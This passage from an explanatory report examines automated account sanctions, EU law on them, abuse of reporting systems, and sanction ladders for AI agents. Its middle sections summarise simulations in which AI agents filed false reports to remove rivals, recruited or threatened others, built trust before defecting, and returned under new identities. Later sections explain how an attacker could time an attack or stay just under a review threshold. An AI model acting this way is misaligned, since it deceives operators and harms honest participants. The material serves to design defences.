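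The directive also addresses some reasons human review fails. Platforms must give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not punish them for doing so.

"Equivalent harm" could include penalties that leave the account open. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. The riders kept their accounts but could have lost much of their income. A person who knew why a rider was absent could have taken the reason into account, which the system did not do.

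#### Four countries out of 27

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia had done so. By 4 December, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) had added Lithuania. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) also counts four.

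About ten other member states had completed consultations or published plans, and a few already met parts of the directive. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. On 25 September, the chamber that represents Germany's states asked the federal government for a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for being late with a law to protect whistle-blowers. Such fines give governments a reason to act, but they don't restore a worker's account.

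About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and for most of them the GDPR is still the main protection against automated suspensions. Because it is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, with no need for a national law.

#### Article 22 and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

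These exceptions leave room for fast automated action, since a person can review the case afterwards. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. But a company has to show that an exception applies, and convenience is not enough.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022 and for telling them too little about the deactivations. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, but the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and that no court has given a final judgment.

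Uber's system temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the system looked for signs such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers had accepted without intending to complete them. The Dutch regulator found that software also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief.

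CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, explains that even the temporary deactivations fell under Article 22, because no person took part and drivers could not earn money in the meantime. A reversible hold can therefore be illegal if it stops someone's income and no exception applies. For a suspected detour, Uber might have withheld only the disputed part of the fare and let the driver keep working. This would be less likely to have an effect serious enough for Article 22 to apply, though no ruling has tested this example.

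Uber called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said that low ratings led to 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That is about one every three days, so if software did make these decisions, a person could have reviewed each one at little cost. The fine also covers fraud suspensions, other years and the failure to inform drivers, so dividing it by 126 to get about €6.5 million per driver is misleading. The Dutch authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. It is about 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

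The case also shows that enforcement can be slow to help the people affected. The French authority received the complaint in 2020, and the fine came six years later. None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate class action for compensation.

#### When a person counts

An operator can't satisfy Article 22 by having someone click "confirm" on every case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated earlier deactivations by Uber as automated decisions, even though staff had played some part in them, because it found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

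The EU's Court of Justice went further the same year in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on that score to accept or refuse customers. By the same reasoning, a detector's score could count as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it. This gives operators a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to measure whether reviewers overrule the detector.

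In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise among member states that appeared to remove the changes to Article 22.

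Member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the existing Article 22 applies unless the two sides adopt a change.

#### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias. Article 14 is weaker than the Platform Work Directive's rule because it lets one person oversee many automated decisions without approving each one.

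The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Normally, at least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act waives this requirement in policing and border control where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

High-risk uses include AI that helps decide whether to dismiss workers or withdraw public benefits, so Article 14 could cover a European system like Michigan's if it used AI. Ordinary social media bans are not listed as high-risk.

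The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most of these uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states confirmed the agreement on 13 May, but Parliament still had to adopt it. Because of the delay, there is no evidence yet of how well operators comply.

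### Appeal

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to a platform free of charge. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces this part of the law, which requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means.

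This allows software to handle much of the review, and the Act doesn't state how long a person must spend on a complaint. A platform that rejects an appeal within minutes hasn't necessarily broken the rule, but it would need to show what its staff contributed. The Act also wouldn't help Jasmine Ault, whose appeal Meta closed that quickly, because she lives in Canada.

Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets are generally exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 23. Their users still have a right to an explanation under Article 17, but the Act gives them no right to complain to the platform or take the dispute to an outside body.

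In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had breached the Digital Services Act by not letting users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. The finding is not a final ruling, and Meta can respond to it. The maximum fine under the Act is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Both sides must engage in good faith, even though the decision isn't binding. Platforms rarely sent Appeals Centre Europe the evidence in suspension cases, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to engage in good faith.

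The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to reply in writing within two weeks when a worker asks for a review. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation. Seattle also gives companies 14 days to answer a challenge, and someone with the authority to reinstate the worker must certify the response.

None of these appeal rules automatically restores access while a case is open. A driver locked out for two weeks can lose half a month's income. The UK's 90-day notice gives bank customers more protection, because they can complain before the account closes. They can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it.

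A Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas suggests why these rights matter. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third of respondents said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Companies later cleared nearly half of those workers, or about one in seven respondents. The figures rely on workers' own accounts, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. The one-in-seven figure also omits workers who were wrongly deactivated but never cleared.

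The threat of deactivation can do harm even when nobody loses an account. In Human Rights Watch's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. An appeal after deactivation would not help a driver who took such a ride to keep their account.

### When the account belongs to an AI agent

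These laws protect people and sometimes companies. An AI agent has no legal standing, so if a service wrongly revokes its access, any claim belongs to the person or company that operates it.

The operator's rights depend on which law applies. The Digital Services Act covers companies as well as individuals, so a firm whose agent posts on a social network could demand reasons if the network suspended the firm's account over those posts. Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, so a self-employed person who lost their income because a service blocked their agent might be able to use it. If a cloud provider cuts off a company's agent because of suspicious sign-ins, the company will probably have to rely on its contract.

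The operator also has to prove that the agent is its own. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that would link each agent to an identified person or organisation, showing who is liable for harm the agent causes and who holds the rights arising from its work. A service could also use the register to determine whom to notify before or after a sanction, and whose appeal to accept.

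## False reports and other abuse of enforcement

Rights to notice, delay and appeal also help guilty users, some of whom will exploit them. A reporting tool can do more direct damage, because it lets one user trigger a sanction against another. YouTube found that more than 6% of the videos people asked it to remove through its public copyright form in the second half of 2023 were targets of abusive requests.

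People can make false reports without malice. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites evidence that people are more likely to report a statement as misinformation if it opposes their political views, even when it is accurate. An operator therefore has to stop people from lying in reports without punishing those who make honest mistakes.

### Agents that report their rivals

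In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied false reporting in simulated groups of AI agents, half good and half bad. In one environment, agents advertised products on a social network and competed for simulated users' votes. In another, pairs of chatbots competed to give the answer that users preferred. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake and could destroy the stock by taking too much. Each environment had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and agents could report one another in every round, for up to 15 rounds. A removed agent earned nothing more, so an agent could gain from the removal of a rival that had followed the rules.

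Ye and Steinhardt created some of the bad agents by training a language model on bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The training data contained nothing about reports. The researchers created others by prompting the model with instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to openly misusing the reporting system.

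Under the first rule tested, any report immediately removed its target. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the specially trained bad agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. Only the bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors. In rare cases, they also tried to recruit other agents to file reports, or threatened rivals.

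In the fishing environment, the same bad agents mostly told the truth, and the rule removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the bad agents were acting out of self-interest, since an agent that overfishes leaves less for everyone else. In the other two environments, an agent benefits from the removal of any competitor. Agents prompted to win at all costs filed false reports even in the fishing environment, and got most of the group removed within three rounds.

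An operator could use this finding by giving less weight to reports against the reporter's direct competitors. But competitors are often the first to notice cheating, so the operator would also miss some real violations.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared immediate removal with four other rules.

Under the checking rule, a small AI model reads the target's recent activity and the reporter's reason, and the system removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. However, every report requires a check, and an agent whose false report fails can file another in the next round without penalty.

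Under another rule, the system also removes any agent whose report the model rejects. This discourages lying, but an honest agent that makes one mistake gets the same punishment as a habitual liar.

The remaining two rules give each agent a reputation as a reporter. In the simpler version, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, or about 0.67. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the system checks the target once that score reaches 0.67, so a single report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. The system then updates the reputation of everyone who reported the target and resets the suspicion score. The weakness is that an agent can file one false report for every two valid ones and keep its starting reputation forever.

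The last rule makes each false report more costly than the one before:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Ye and Steinhardt set k, which controls the size of the penalty, to 3. The effects are steep:

| False reports | Reputation with no valid reports | Valid reports needed to return to 0.67 | Reports of this weight needed to trigger a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
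| 1 | 0.33 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 36 | 7 |

Under both reputation rules, a false report never removes the agent that filed it. It only reduces the influence of that agent's reports.

### Which rule worked best

Ye and Steinhardt tested the five rules in 12 settings, which combined the three environments with four kinds of bad agent. They scored each rule by comparing the share of rule-breakers it removed with the share of rule-abiding agents it removed as the simulation went on. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. These are the scores for the specially trained agents and for those that a prompt explicitly told to misuse reports:

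| Rule | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, told to misuse | Chatbots, told to misuse | Fishing, told to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
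| Reputation with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Ye and Steinhardt report that checking beat immediate removal in all 12 settings. Their published scores are tied at 0.92 in one of the fishing settings, so any advantage there was too small to show after rounding.

Removing agents that filed false reports gave the best result wherever a prompt told agents to misuse reports, because constant lying makes an agent easy to identify. But with the specially trained chatbots, this rule did worse than chance. It removed good agents when they filed mistaken reports, and also when the model that checked reports wrongly marked their accurate ones as false.

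Escalating penalties ranked first or second in 11 of 12 settings and a close third in the other. Their lowest score was 1.77, while the lowest for removing false reporters was 0.72. In eight settings they also needed less checking than a system that checked every report. They are the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

The case for removing false reporters would probably be weaker on a real service, where far fewer than half the users are bad. Suppose each bad user files ten times as many false reports as each good one. If half the users are bad, they file about 91% of the false reports. If 1% are bad, they file only about 9%, and the rule would mostly punish good users for honest mistakes.

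The evidence has other limits. Language models judged both the reports and the final results, and a more expensive model agreed with the final judge on 81–89% of agents. Ye and Steinhardt did not simulate attempts to deceive the judges, and removal was the only sanction. They suggest that suspension or reduced visibility might harm innocent agents less but also deter violations less, and leave this for future work.

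Fifteen rounds were also too few to reveal a problem with escalating penalties. Suppose an honest agent is wrong in 5% of its reports. By its sixth mistake, after 120 reports, its reputation would be below the starting level, and after 1,000 reports it would be about 0.20. The rule would eventually ignore the most active honest reporters. Gradually reducing the weight of old mistakes would prevent this, but liars could then recover their influence by waiting.

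### When liars outnumber honest reporters

Reputation gives little protection if most of the reports are false. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm et al., 2026) introduces Cairn, a service in which AI agents rate tools, data sources and one another. In simulations, some agents gave every other agent the lowest possible rating. They caused almost no wrongful flags while they were a clear minority, but as they approached half the group, the system flagged nearly all the honest agents. An operator might see no sign of trouble until shortly before the ratings became useless.

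Where identities are cheap, an attacker can create enough of them to form a majority. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004, a public system for registering and rating AI agents, on three blockchains. The median cost of building or destroying a reputation ranged from about a quarter of a cent to 5.5 cents. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated fake identities.

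Deleting the suspect ratings would have left 16% of rated agents on one blockchain, 78% on another and 87% on the third with no valid ratings. Some of those agents may have done nothing wrong, and they would have had to start again.

An operator can also limit who may report. YouTube does this with Content ID, which automatically compares uploaded videos with reference files from copyright owners. A single inaccurate or abusive file can cause thousands of false claims, so YouTube gives access to only a few thousand vetted users, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Many other copyright owners want access but have to use less powerful tools.

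### Flooding appeals

Appeals take up reviewers' time even when they are hopeless. Suppose reviewers can decide 1,000 appeals a day, 500 honest users file one each, and an abuser with 200 banned accounts files 20 from each. That makes 4,500 appeals, and if reviewers take them at random, they will reach only about 111 of the honest users' appeals on the first day.

Allowing one open appeal per sanction would cut the total to 700 appeals, all of which reviewers could decide that day. But the limit would hurt people who learn something new after they appeal. Athenia Rodney, for example, realised only after searching her group's photos that hackers had probably taken over her accounts. The system should therefore let users add evidence to an open appeal and accept a second appeal if it contains new evidence.

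Google uses stricter limits in the EU. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) states that Maps and the Play app store don't accept repeat appeals. On Google Shopping, the company suspended 40,355 users' right to appeal in the first half of 2025 because they had repeatedly filed "manifestly unfounded" complaints. It suspended only 67 users for repeatedly filing unfounded legal notices against other people's content. Those users normally receive a warning first, and a suspension lasts up to six months.

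These limits put innocent users at risk, because many appeals to Google succeed. In the same period, Google reversed its original decision in about 61% of the Maps appeals it decided and 73% of the Shopping appeals. If Google wrongly rejects a Maps user's only appeal, the user cannot ask for another review. Someone who loses the right to appeal because of several bad complaints may also be unable to challenge a later sanction that is wrong. A milder limit would be to move that person's appeals to the back of the queue instead of closing them unread.

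The number of suspensions across all large platforms is harder to interpret. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counts 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded appeals and 438 for unfounded notices in the second half of 2025, and concludes that platforms suspend far more people for bad appeals than for bad reports. But YouTube accounts for about 1.5 million of the suspensions for appeals. In its report for the previous six months, Google said that YouTube did not restrict users' ability to appeal, and separately counted 114,362 suspended appeals about advertisements on YouTube. Maynard's larger figure may therefore consist mostly of suspended appeals about advertisements rather than suspended people.

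A surge in appeals doesn't prove abuse either. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but between those dates it had begun to cover Instagram and account suspensions. About half of all disputes it received were ineligible, and many of the users who submitted them may have misunderstood which cases it accepts.

Reporting systems face the same pressure on a larger scale. Google Search processed more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. The number rose because of automated reports, mostly from one sender, and many requests concerned pages that Google had never indexed. A program can discard those requests without a reviewer, but dishonest requests about indexed pages are harder to detect automatically.

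### Timing an attack

An abuser who knows how long a safeguard lasts can plan around it. If a hold expires after 24 hours unless a reviewer renews it, a thief might act on Friday evening, when few reviewers are working, and regain access on Saturday. The operator could pause the countdown until reviewers return, but an innocent user flagged at 9 p.m. on Friday would then remain restricted until at least 9 a.m. on Monday, 60 hours instead of 24. Weekend staff would better protect both theft victims and wrongly flagged users, but would cost more.

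Abusers can also behave well until they have earned trust. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that gave correct answers for a while and then only wrong ones. Cairn caught 95% of them during the simulation and the rest when the simulation ran longer. Late detection matters because a single wrong answer may cause a serious loss if the agent handles large payments. An operator can limit the loss by requiring separate approval for unusually large transactions, even from trusted agents, but this would also slow down honest agents.

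Abusers can also wait for the evidence against them to fade. Cairn halves the weight of a rating every three days, so after 12 days only about 6% remains. In the simulations, agents that Cairn had flagged got little work until the evidence against them faded. Other agents then used them again, and Cairn flagged them again. A longer half-life would make abusers wait longer, but it would do the same to agents with undeserved bad ratings.

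Shutting out every agent with a poor rating would not solve this. When Chard and colleagues sent work only to agents with good scores, Cairn stopped receiving evidence about the others. Its score for identifying liars, where 1 is perfect, fell to 0.07, from 0.94 when poorly rated agents still received some work. An innocent agent that was shut out would also have no chance to improve its rating. Small, low-risk tasks would let both liars and innocent agents show how they behave, though whoever assigns the tasks has to accept some bad results.

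### Staying just below a threshold

Any fixed threshold also lets an abuser work out how much abuse is safe. Ye and Steinhardt calculated how many false reports an agent can file without falling below its starting reputation if it first builds up credit with valid reports. By their formulas, 100 out of 300 reports can be false under the simpler reputation rule. If every false report counted three times as much as a valid one, the limit would be 42. With escalating penalties, it is nine.

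The calculation covers one agent acting alone. Several agents could divide the false reports among themselves so that none of them files many, and a more sophisticated agent could change its behaviour as its reputation changes.

Random checks below the threshold make such planning riskier. If an operator reviews 2% of low-scoring accounts each day, an abuser has about a 13% chance of avoiding review for 100 days, since 0.98^100 is about 0.13. But on a service with a million low-scoring accounts, that would mean 20,000 reviews a day, nearly all of innocent people. The operator would have to check far fewer accounts or use a program for the first look. Reviewers would also make mistakes, so a random check should never lead directly to a severe sanction.

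Keeping the threshold secret takes less effort, but abusers can often find it by testing many accounts. Honest users have no such way to learn it and may cross it by accident. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and penalties but not the exact scores that trigger a review.

### Returning under a new identity

With escalating penalties, an agent that has filed one false report needs six valid ones to recover its reputation. If creating a new account is easier, it will abandon the old one. AI agents may be able to do this with almost no effort. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) give the example of a developer who changes 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and releases it again as "Model A.1". There is no accepted standard for deciding whether Model A.1 is a new agent.

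Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice between keeping a good reputation and cheating once before starting again. In simplified form, cheating pays when

G > L + C + S

where G is the immediate gain, L is the future income the agent loses with its reputation, C is the cost of returning, and S is any stake, or deposit, that it forfeits. A good reputation increases L, which discourages cheating. But it also attracts more valuable work, which gives the agent more to steal and increases G. Reputation alone may therefore fail to restrain an agent when a new identity is cheap and trust is quick to rebuild.

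Suppose an agent could steal $500, would lose $300 of income while it rebuilt its reputation, and could create a new identity for $1. Cheating would gain it $199, so a stake of $200 would be just enough to deter it. An honest agent would have to post the same stake, which would cost it $20 a year at 10% interest, and it could lose the whole $200 to a wrongful sanction. A stake also gives rivals another reason to file false reports. The operator should therefore freeze a disputed stake and take it only after any appeal has failed.

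Another defense is to give newcomers little influence until they have a record. *Internet 3.0* (2025) proposes that a new agent's reports gain influence gradually, unless the agent provides a stake or stronger proof of identity. It also proposes tolerating small discrepancies in reports so that honest errors don't lead to penalties. Honest newcomers have to wait before their reports carry much weight, and a patient attacker can still prepare many identities in advance.

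Identity checks make it harder for a banned person to return, but they exclude people who lack documents or have good reasons to remain anonymous. Linking new accounts to banned ones avoids that problem, but one wrong link can spread a sanction to an innocent person's other accounts, as some YouTube creators found.

An agent's operator can also keep a trusted name while replacing the model behind it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that a change of model should cancel the old evidence and trigger new tests. This would stop a weak or malicious model from inheriting a good reputation, but honest developers would have to earn trust again after each upgrade, and some might delay security fixes to avoid that. An operator could reduce this burden by provisionally keeping the old reputation for low-risk work while testing the new version.

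## Sanction ladders proposed for AI agents

A sanction ladder is an ordered series of sanctions from mild to severe. It lets a system remove an AI agent's access one step at a time and restore it the same way, so an operator that doubts the agent has options between full trust and a ban. Several 2026 papers propose such ladders for agents or the tools they use, but so far the evidence comes only from simulations and small prototypes. Claude Code's automatic check is in real use, but it has a much simpler form of escalation, in which it stops and asks a person after repeated blocks.

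### A ladder for telecom tools

The most detailed design comes from Ericsson, which makes equipment for mobile networks. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes AgentToolMO, a shared record of how far to trust each tool that AI agents use to run a network. One such tool might recommend how to tilt antennas. Agents often rely on another company's tools, and if that company restricts a faulty tool internally, the company running the agents may never find out. AgentToolMO would notify every company whose agents use the tool.

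Each tool has a score:

score = 100 − (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + w₅ × p₅), but never below 0

Each p is a penalty from 0 to 100 for one kind of evidence, and the weights w add up to 1. The five kinds of evidence are:

- recommendations that drift from approved settings
- access to equipment outside the tool's permitted area
- worse network performance after the tool's changes
- inconsistent recommendations
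- recent anomalies, whose penalty decays over time

A new tool spends at least seven days in a learning period. After that it moves between four main states:

| State | When a tool enters it from above | What the tool may do | What it needs to move back up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | – | Everything | – |
| Monitored | Score below 70 | Everything, under closer watch | 14 days without an anomaly and a score of at least 80 |
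| Restricted | Score below 50, after 24 hours in Monitored | Read data only | An operator's approval and a score of at least 70 |
| Revoked | Score below 20, after 4 hours in Restricted | Nothing | An operator's approval and a fix for the cause |

A tool normally drops one step at a time, however far its score falls, so going from Trusted to Revoked takes at least 28 hours. If the score recovers during a wait, the system cancels the next step.

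A revoked tool must also complete an observation period before it regains full trust. After the first revocation, this period lasts seven days, and it doubles with each later revocation up to a maximum of 56 days.

### The running example

Sharma and colleagues describe how one tool, CellConfigOptimizer, moves down the ladder. A faulty update makes its recommendations drift, which incurs a penalty of 60. Weighted at 0.3, the penalty lowers the tool's score by 18 points to 82. A drop in network performance and an anomaly then deduct 10 and 3 points, which brings the score to 69 and changes the tool's status to Monitored. A day later the score has fallen to 45, and the tool loses its write access.

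The system then searches the previous 72 hours of records and finds 847 changes that the tool made to 12 cells (the areas that antennas serve). It traces these changes to three virtual networks. The operator can check those changes first instead of undoing every recent change.

The weights limit how much any one kind of evidence can lower a tool's score. The largest possible drift penalty takes a tool from 100 points to 70, which keeps it on the top step, Trusted. In one of the paper's illustrations, a tool loses 15 points for reaching outside its permitted area. These limits protect a healthy tool from a single faulty measurement, but they also let a tool behave very badly in one respect and remain Trusted.

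AgentToolMO also merges penalties that share a cause. If one action produces two kinds of evidence about the same equipment within 60 seconds, only the larger penalty counts. Route flap damping lacked such a safeguard, so it penalized healthy routes for a single change.

If the performance drop had followed the drifting settings within a minute, only 18 of those 28 points would have counted under the merging rule. The score would have been 79, and the faulty tool would have stayed Trusted.

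In an extreme case, the rule could make revocation impossible. With the weights in the example, drift can remove 30 points, a performance drop 25, and everything else 45. If drift and performance drops always occur together, the tool can lose at most 75 points through its own behaviour. Its score would then never fall below 25, and revocation requires a score below 20.

### Passing on part of the suspicion

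A tool that relies on a faulty tool may produce faulty results itself. AgentToolMO therefore passes on part of the penalty. If the original penalty is P, a tool d steps away loses

P × g^d

points, where g is 0.5 by default and the spread stops after three steps. In the running example, P is 18. A tool called SliceResourceAllocator uses CellConfigOptimizer's output directly, so it loses 9 points. Its score falls from 95 to 86, and it stays Trusted. A tool two steps away would lose 4.5 points, and one three steps away 2.25.

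A penalty that arrives this way never spreads further, so the chain cannot keep growing as it can in the branching formula for cascades.

AgentToolMO's rule is much gentler than the design for financial institutions described earlier, in which one simulated failure stopped six other agents. A penalty of 30 would take 15, 7.5 or 3.75 points from each of those six, depending on whether they were one, two or three steps away from the failed agent. If they started at 95, none would drop to Monitored. A false alarm would then do them no harm, but if the failure was real, they would keep working with bad data.

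The rule is harsher when several tools fail together. Suppose a bad software update gives four tools a penalty of 30 each, and a healthy tool depends on all four. The healthy tool loses 15 points for each failed tool, falls from 100 to 40, and can lose write access a day later. The merging rule doesn't prevent this, because it groups evidence about a single tool's actions, not penalties from several tools.

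The design also has no step that returns the points if the original suspicion proves wrong. An operator who clears the first tool would have to find and correct the score of every tool that depends on it.

### What the simulation measured

Sharma and colleagues simulated three companies with 15 agents and 30 tools. Faults occurred at random, about once every two hours, and each took 10 to 30 points from one tool. Each of the 1,000 runs covered 72 hours.

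In the simulation, a fault affected an average of 7.71 services when nobody tracked trust, 3.82 when each company tracked only its own tools, and 3.01 with AgentToolMO. Direct links between each pair of companies brought the average to 3.24, so most of AgentToolMO's improvement over separate tracking came simply from notifying the other companies. The simulation used assumed delays for each kind of notice rather than measurements from a real network.

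Spreading suspicion made no visible difference to this result. The number of affected services was 3.03 whether g was 0.1 or 0.9, because the simulation counted only how often agents used a faulty tool before the notice arrived. Spreading suspicion may well prevent later damage, but this measure could not detect that.

In another 200 runs, the researchers checked whether the spread flagged the right tools. At g = 0.5, precision was 68.3%, so almost a third of the tools it flagged were healthy. Recall, the share of affected tools that it flagged, was 91.7%.

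Both figures probably overstate how well the design works. The simulation created truly faulty tools by giving each tool that the spread had reached a 30% chance of a new fault, so faults were especially common where the system was already checking. The simulated network was also in poor condition, with a new fault in each tool every two and a half days on average. Many tools would have had low scores already, so a small extra penalty could push them past a threshold. In a healthier network, the spread would flag fewer tools and probably miss more of the affected ones.

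The test of the merging rule gives clearer support. About 23% of faults produced several penalties from one action. Merging them cut the average penalty from 18.7 points to 14.2, and unnecessary state changes from 0.31 to 0.19 per fault. The share of tools revoked only because of accumulated penalties fell from 4.1% to 1.8%.

The paper also reports zero unnecessary revocations, meaning that the system revoked no tool with a score above 50, the threshold for restriction. The ladder's rules already forbid such revocations, so the result doesn't measure how often a low score was a mistake.

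### Why stronger spread looked more accurate

In the simulation, the false positive rate fell from 36.9% to 19.5% as suspicion spread more strongly (g rose from 0.1 to 0.9), even though the spread affected more than three times as many tools.

Part of the explanation is the definition. Sharma and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of flagged tools that were healthy, which is 100% minus precision. Multiplying that share by the number of affected tools gives a different picture:

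| g | Tools affected per fault | Share that were healthy | Healthy tools affected per fault | Faulty tools affected per fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 36.9% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 37.1% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 31.7% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 25.2% | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 19.5% | 0.12 | 0.52 |

The number of healthy tools affected nearly doubled between the first row and the last. Their share of all affected tools fell because the number of faulty tools affected more than quadrupled.

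Sharma and colleagues suggest that small penalties mostly push tools across a threshold they were already near, while large ones separate healthy tools from compromised ones more decisively. The claim about large penalties is hard to accept, because the penalty depends only on the original fault and the distance from it, so a healthy tool and a faulty one at the same distance lose the same number of points. A larger penalty can improve precision only if most tools near a fault are affected. It could easily make precision worse where tools check the data they receive or rarely use the faulty source.

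The paper's advice on g is also inconsistent. One passage suggests a low value for safety-critical services to miss fewer faults, but a table recommends 0.7 to 0.9 for the same services. The simulation supports the table, since it flagged the fewest faulty tools when g was low.

### A day with full access

The 24-hour wait protects tools from brief disturbances, such as a dip in performance during maintenance. It also lets a compromised tool keep changing the network for a day. CellConfigOptimizer made 847 changes in 72 hours, and at that rate it would make about 280 more while it was Monitored.

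A critical violation by a tool in its learning period leads to immediate revocation, while an established tool that did the same thing would keep its write access for at least a day. An attacker would therefore do best to take over a tool that the network already trusts.

In the running example, the agent that uses CellConfigOptimizer avoids this danger because it stops using the tool as soon as it is notified of the Monitored state. If every agent did so, the mildest step on the ladder would work like a block, and a false alarm would do correspondingly more harm. If agents kept using the tool, they could call it 2,880 times in a day at the simulation's rate of two calls a minute. The count of three affected services does not include those calls.

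A narrow hold would deal with both problems. The system could immediately require approval for the changes that could do the most damage and let the rest through. If a tenth of CellConfigOptimizer's changes needed approval, people would have about 28 to review during the day.

An operator who is sure that a tool is compromised needs to be able to stop it immediately, but the ladder as written provides no direct way to do so. Even when an operator requests revocation, the tool must have a score below 20 and have spent four hours in Restricted. Changing the thresholds overrides the waits, but the system then re-evaluates every tool under the same policy.

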